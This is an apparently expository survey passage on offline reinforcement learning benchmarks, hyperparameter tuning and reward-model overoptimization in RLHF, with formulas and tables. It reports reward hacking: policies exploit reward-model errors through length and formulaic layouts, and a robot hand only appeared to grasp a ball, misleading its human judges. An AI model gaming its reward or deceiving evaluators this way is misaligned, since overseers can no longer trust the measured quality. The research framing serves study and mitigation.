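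NeoRL is still a set of simulators, and most of its "operators" are partly trained agents. Its successor, NeoRL-2, adds delays and outside disturbances, with tasks based on industry, nuclear fusion and health care. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) compares methods on NeoRL-2. TD3+BC was the strongest existing method, ahead of more complicated ones such as EDAC, but the paper's own method did better, with the best score on four of seven datasets.

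Park and colleagues made OGBench's tasks harder instead. The benchmark has 85 datasets from eight kinds of environment, designed to test skills such as stitching, planning over long tasks and coping with random outcomes. For ordinary offline learning, each environment has five goals, and a program labels the same recorded steps with rewards for one goal at a time (*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*). The best methods in Li and Levine's comparison succeed around 45% of the time, which leaves plenty of room to tell methods apart.

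This design favours value learning. The recorded behaviour wasn't aimed at the goal that later defines the reward, so copying all of it can't work well. NeoRL's behaviour policies were trained for the reward that the benchmark measures, which makes cloning a much stronger competitor there.

### How rankings change with the tasks

Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, measured how much the choice of tasks matters. They trained ten algorithms on 114 datasets from Minari and their own Atari recordings, usually with about 200 settings per algorithm and dataset. Testing each policy for 100 episodes took about 20,000 episodes per algorithm and dataset. This is far more online testing than any real offline problem would allow, but they report it openly and score each algorithm by the average of its best quarter of settings instead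 of its single best.

Scores varied more between hyperparameter settings than between random seeds in 92% of the combinations compared. Repeating one configuration with many seeds, as papers often do, therefore misses most of the uncertainty. Tuning also changed how the algorithms ranked. On 49 shared datasets, BCQ ranked above IQL with settings based on the original papers, but below it after tuning.

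They then drew random subsets of the 57 continuous-control datasets and checked how often a different algorithm came first on both of their summary measures:

| Datasets in the subset | Different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |

Many papers use about this many datasets. A researcher who selected the tasks deliberately could affect the results much more. Omi and colleagues found three sets of 10 to 12 datasets, each of which put a different algorithm clearly in first place.

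Rankings also changed with the source of the data. Omi and colleagues compared datasets from people, trained agents, scripts, clones, and agents combined with planners. The rank correlation between sources averaged about 0.17, compared with 0.26 between random groups of the same sizes. Four of the five groups have only four to eight datasets, so the exact values are uncertain.

Imitation did best overall. ACT, which uses a transformer to predict short sequences of actions, led on continuous control, and filtered cloning led on Atari. CQL came last on continuous control but third on Atari. The Atari data came from trained agents, with about 100,000 states per game. On Agarwal and colleagues' much larger and more varied logs, cloning did poorly and ordinary Q-learning did well, so whether imitation beats value learning on Atari depends on the dataset.

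The basic failure does not depend on the benchmark in this way. Critics trained without a correction for extrapolation error overvalued unseen actions on running robots and in Atari games, sometimes by factors of thousands, far more than a lucky choice of settings could produce.

### When online tuning is legitimate

Fu and colleagues had good reason to use simulators, because comparing methods on real data would require every researcher to have either access to the same real system or a reliable way to estimate returns from records. They cite a 2017 advertising competition in which off-policy evaluation was so noisy, despite an enormous dataset, that the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline. With a shared simulator, anyone can measure a policy's true return almost exactly and repeat the test.

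Tuning online is also reasonable when the eventual user can do it. If a warehouse can safely try eight policies on a robot for an afternoon, the best of the eight scores is the right one to report. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this choice part of the method, which trains a varied set of policies offline, predicts how much each would improve with further training, and fine-tunes the most promising one. It switches if another policy starts to look more promising. When online tuning is hidden, readers can't tell whether they could run the same number of trials.

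Reporting in 2026 is better but uneven. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Jackson and colleagues' bandit test on six OGBench datasets, with budgets of up to 200 evaluations, and reports scores with minimal tuning alongside the tuned scores. Ni and colleagues score their NeoRL policies at the final training step instead of picking a checkpoint. *Entropy-Regularized Adjoint Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows Li and Levine in tuning on two tasks from each OGBench domain, and tries only a few settings to avoid overfitting. This is close to the split that Fu and colleagues proposed in 2020, but an average over all five tasks in a domain still includes the two used for tuning.

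## Overoptimizing learned reward models

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers of language models train a *reward model* to predict whether an answer is helpful. They need one because no program can compute helpfulness the way it computes a benchmark's reward. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a network learns to give the preferred answer a higher score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well.

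Optimizing against a learned reward model resembles offline reinforcement learning. The human comparisons used to train the reward model are the fixed dataset, the reward model is the critic, and a complete answer is a single action. An answer unlike any that people compared is an out-of-distribution action. Optimization favours answers with high scores, so it tends to find those that the reward model scores too highly.

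Optimizing a learned reward model differs from offline reinforcement learning in two important ways. First, each answer gets one score and the episode ends, so errors can't spread through bootstrapping, although removing bootstrapping wasn't enough to prevent failure in the tandem experiments on Atari. Second, developers can usually pay people to compare new answers, while a strictly offline learner can't collect new data.

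### Designs that fool the model

Some design problems also have a single step, but new labels are expensive. Testing a protein means synthesizing it, and testing a robot's body means building it. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar, et al., 2021) trains a model on past designs to predict their measured scores. It uses CQL's loss, with a design in place of the action and a measurement in place of the Bellman target. During training, the algorithm starts from recorded designs, takes 50 steps in the direction that raises the predicted score, and lowers the predictions for the designs it reaches. The final search also takes 50 steps, starting from the best recorded design, so it stays roughly where training has lowered the predictions. Under smoothness assumptions and with a large enough penalty, the average prediction for the designs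 found this way is at most their true average score.

On a task of designing a four-legged robot's body, following the gradient of an ordinary model led to a score of 0.293, compared with 0.565 for the best design in the data. Averaging an ensemble of models raised the score only to 0.445. The conservative method was the only one to beat the best recorded design on all seven tasks, and its normalized average was 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the averaged ensemble. But it was best or tied for best on only four tasks, and an earlier method based on a generative model matched that count. On a task with DNA sequences of length 8, of which there are only 65,536, the ordinary model scored slightly higher than the conservative method (0.977 against 0.945).

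These scores are for the best of 128 proposed designs, chosen after testing all of them. A laboratory that could build only one design should expect a lower score.

### True reward rises, then falls

To measure the same effect in language models, researchers need to know the true reward of a huge number of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on most of those labels, then optimized against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

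They used two kinds of optimization. *Best-of-$n$ sampling* generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The other was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

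where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With invented coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the curve looks like this:

| Answers sampled | KL divergence | True reward gained |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |

Choosing among 60,000 answers is then hardly better than choosing among four. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

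Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent normal noise of the same variance, raising the proxy score by 2 raises the expected true reward by 1. The expected true reward rises more slowly than the proxy score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers outside the proxy's training distribution. For example, longer answers may always be better in the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length past the point where it helps.

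They didn't test this explanation directly, but their data experiments fit it. Training a proxy four times on the same comparisons didn't improve the gold score, while training on four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. Larger proxies also led to less overoptimization.

Overoptimization also occurs in *direct alignment* methods, which train the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's preferences are the measure of quality. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

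### When staying close isn't enough

RLHF usually includes a penalty on the KL divergence from the starting model, much like the policy constraints in offline reinforcement learning. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early. It didn't raise the gold score attainable at a given divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on hyperparameters.

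One reason for doubt is that the starting model often isn't the behaviour policy. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the answers people compared generally came from other sources. A policy can therefore stay close to the starting model and still produce answers that the comparisons don't cover.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty can also fail because of the shape of the reward model's errors. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. Suppose the policy raises the probability of answers scoring above $t$ to $1/t$ and otherwise behaves like the starting model. This adds about 1 or more to the average score. The cost in KL divergence depends on how rare those answers were to begin with:

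| $t$ | Original probability $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | Original probability $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.002 |

When the errors have a heavy tail, the penalty almost disappears as they become more extreme. A policy can reach any average score this way while giving nearly the same answers as before, so its true quality hardly changes.

The penalty works when the score's errors have light tails and are unrelated to quality. The best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{U/\beta}$, where the score $U$ is the true value $V$ plus an error $X$. This factor is the product of $e^{V/\beta}$ and $e^{X/\beta}$. If $X$ is independent of $V$, the second factor doesn't change how good the answers are, so loosening the penalty always favours better ones.

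Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences that one of the models scores too highly. Producing the best sequence they found 1% of the time would require 13.35 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain Gao and colleagues' curves, unless the reward models Gao and colleagues used were different. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality, because the features that earn an answer too high a score also make it worse.

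### Penalizing rare answers more heavily

The logarithm in the KL divergence makes huge probability ratios look small. The $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) divergence uses the ratio itself:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model. CQL's implied penalty contains the same sum, with the behaviour policy in place of $\pi_0$. In the heavy-tailed example, this divergence is about 100 for $t = 100$ and 10,000 for $t = 10{,}000$, so the penalty now grows as the policy exploits rarer errors. The penalty can still fail if the tail is $1/t^{1.5}$, which has infinite variance, because even the $\chi^2$ divergence then shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows.

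*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proves a guarantee for direct alignment with a $\chi^2$ penalty. Let $C$ be the coverage coefficient of the policy used for comparison, $\varepsilon$ the statistical error and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The main terms in the bound on the shortfall are

$$2\varepsilon\sqrt{C} + 2\beta C + \frac{4\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 2\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, they add up to $8\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$. As with pessimism in offline reinforcement learning, single-policy coverage is enough, but the ideal $\beta$ depends on $C$, which a developer doesn't know.

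Best-of-$n$ sampling has no such protection when $n$ is large. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs problems in which best-of-$n$ has a loss of at least about $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the reward model's error. To see how a small error can cause a large loss, suppose the reward model is exact except on one bad answer, which the language model produces 0.3% of the time. If the reward model scores that answer 0.91 too high, its root-mean-square error is only 0.05. The bad answer appears in 3% of samples of ten but in 95% of samples of a thousand, and best-of-$n$ selects it whenever it has the highest score.

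### Ensembles of reward models

If several reward models make different mistakes, their disagreement can reveal an overrated answer, as with ensembles of critics. Suppose four of five models score an answer at 3 and the fifth scores it at 8, while all five score another answer at 3.8. The first answer has the higher average, 4 to 3.8, but the second has the higher minimum, 3.8 to 3. Subtracting half the variance from each average also ranks the second higher, because it lowers the first answer's score to 2 and leaves the second's at 3.8.

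Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested these rules in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a gold model with 7 billion parameters. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 12,500 answers, neither pessimistic rule led to any overoptimization, but the plain average still did when labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with noisy ones.

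With PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization, but Coste and colleagues had to add a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 to eliminate it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered performance. Pessimism about the reward therefore let the policy move further from its starting point.

Five reward models were enough here, while SAC-N sometimes needed hundreds of critics. This may be partly because reward models are trained without bootstrapping, which may also make it workable for ensemble members to share weights to save compute. Critics that shared all but their last layer were unreliable in the ant mazes, but *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a reward model with three output layers on one shared network did about as well as three full models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles with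 separate low-rank adapters (small sets of added weights) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles with separate output layers.

Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human comparisons instead of labels from a gold model, were less optimistic. At each model size, they pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained five reward models from each. All 25 reward models of a given size had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on summarization and dialogue. Held-out accuracy, like a critic's held-out loss, doesn't show how a reward model will behave under optimization.

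Ensembles of reward models pretrained with different seeds worked better than ensembles that shared a pretrained model, and both worked better than single reward models. But all members of an ensemble shared some errors, which the policies learned to exploit. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic layouts.

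Comparisons also complicate pessimism because they depend only on differences in reward. Adding 10 to one model's scores for every answer to a prompt leaves its predicted preferences unchanged but makes it useless when taking the minimum across several models. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this by training each pair of scores to add up to roughly zero. Jiang and Xie describe another approach for offline reinforcement learning in general, which is to maximize the worst-case improvement over a reference policy, so that a constant added to every score cancels out. If the true problem is among those considered, the learned policy is never worse than the reference.

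### How much optimization the comparisons support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a developer should optimize with a given number of comparisons, $M$. In their mathematical model, every answer's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. No policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$ can then gain more than

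$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit exists because comparisons provide no information about answers that nobody compared, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. To make use of twice the divergence, a developer needs roughly the square of the number of comparisons, or a million instead of a thousand when $p$ is 1.

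They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score reached by best-of-$n$ sampling grew about as $\sqrt{\log M}$, far more slowly than $\sqrt M$. The exact form is less certain, because for the smallest proxy $\log M$ fitted almost as well with clean labels ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992) and slightly better with noisy ones.

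This is good evidence that the number of comparisons limits useful optimization in current models too. But Aouad and colleagues found each peak by using the gold model, which a real developer can't do. They also only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed language model, so their experiment doesn't show what happens when training changes the language model.

### When the reward is wrong on familiar answers

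Gao and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of all experiments with gold models. The gold model is correct by definition, so the only possible error is the gap between the proxy and the labels, whereas human labels can themselves differ from what people want. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The judges mislabelled behaviour they had watched, so a reward model that reproduced their labels perfectly would also have been wrong.

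A reward model can also learn a spurious correlation from correct labels. If informative answers in the data tend to be longer, the model may reward length, even though padding an answer doesn't improve it. Better coverage helps here only if it includes long, uninformative answers.

Selecting answers for higher reward-model scores can stop improving their true quality even when no answer lies outside the data and the model's errors average zero at every level of quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true quality follows a standard normal distribution. The score is exact except for answers with a quality between −1 and 1, where it has random errors with a variance of 4. The highest scores then belong almost entirely to answers in this range with large errors. As the selected scores rise, average quality approaches 1, whereas with accurate scores it would rise without limit. The paper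 gives the limit as 0, but it works out at 1.

New labels on the optimized answers help separate these cases. If people reject answers that the reward model rates highly, the model was extrapolating badly, and training on the new comparisons should help. Gao and colleagues estimate from their formula that splitting the optimization into $k$ equal stages, and training a new reward model before each one, raises the final score by $\beta d \log k$. With $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ and $d = 10$, four stages would raise it from 4.2 to 7.7. This estimate assumes that the coefficients stay the same from stage to stage, which Gao and colleagues didn't test.

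If people prefer the optimized answers even though those answers are worse, more comparisons of the same kind will only make the reward model better at predicting people's mistaken preferences. The developer then needs a better way to judge answers, such as checking their claims or testing whether the robot can lift the ball.
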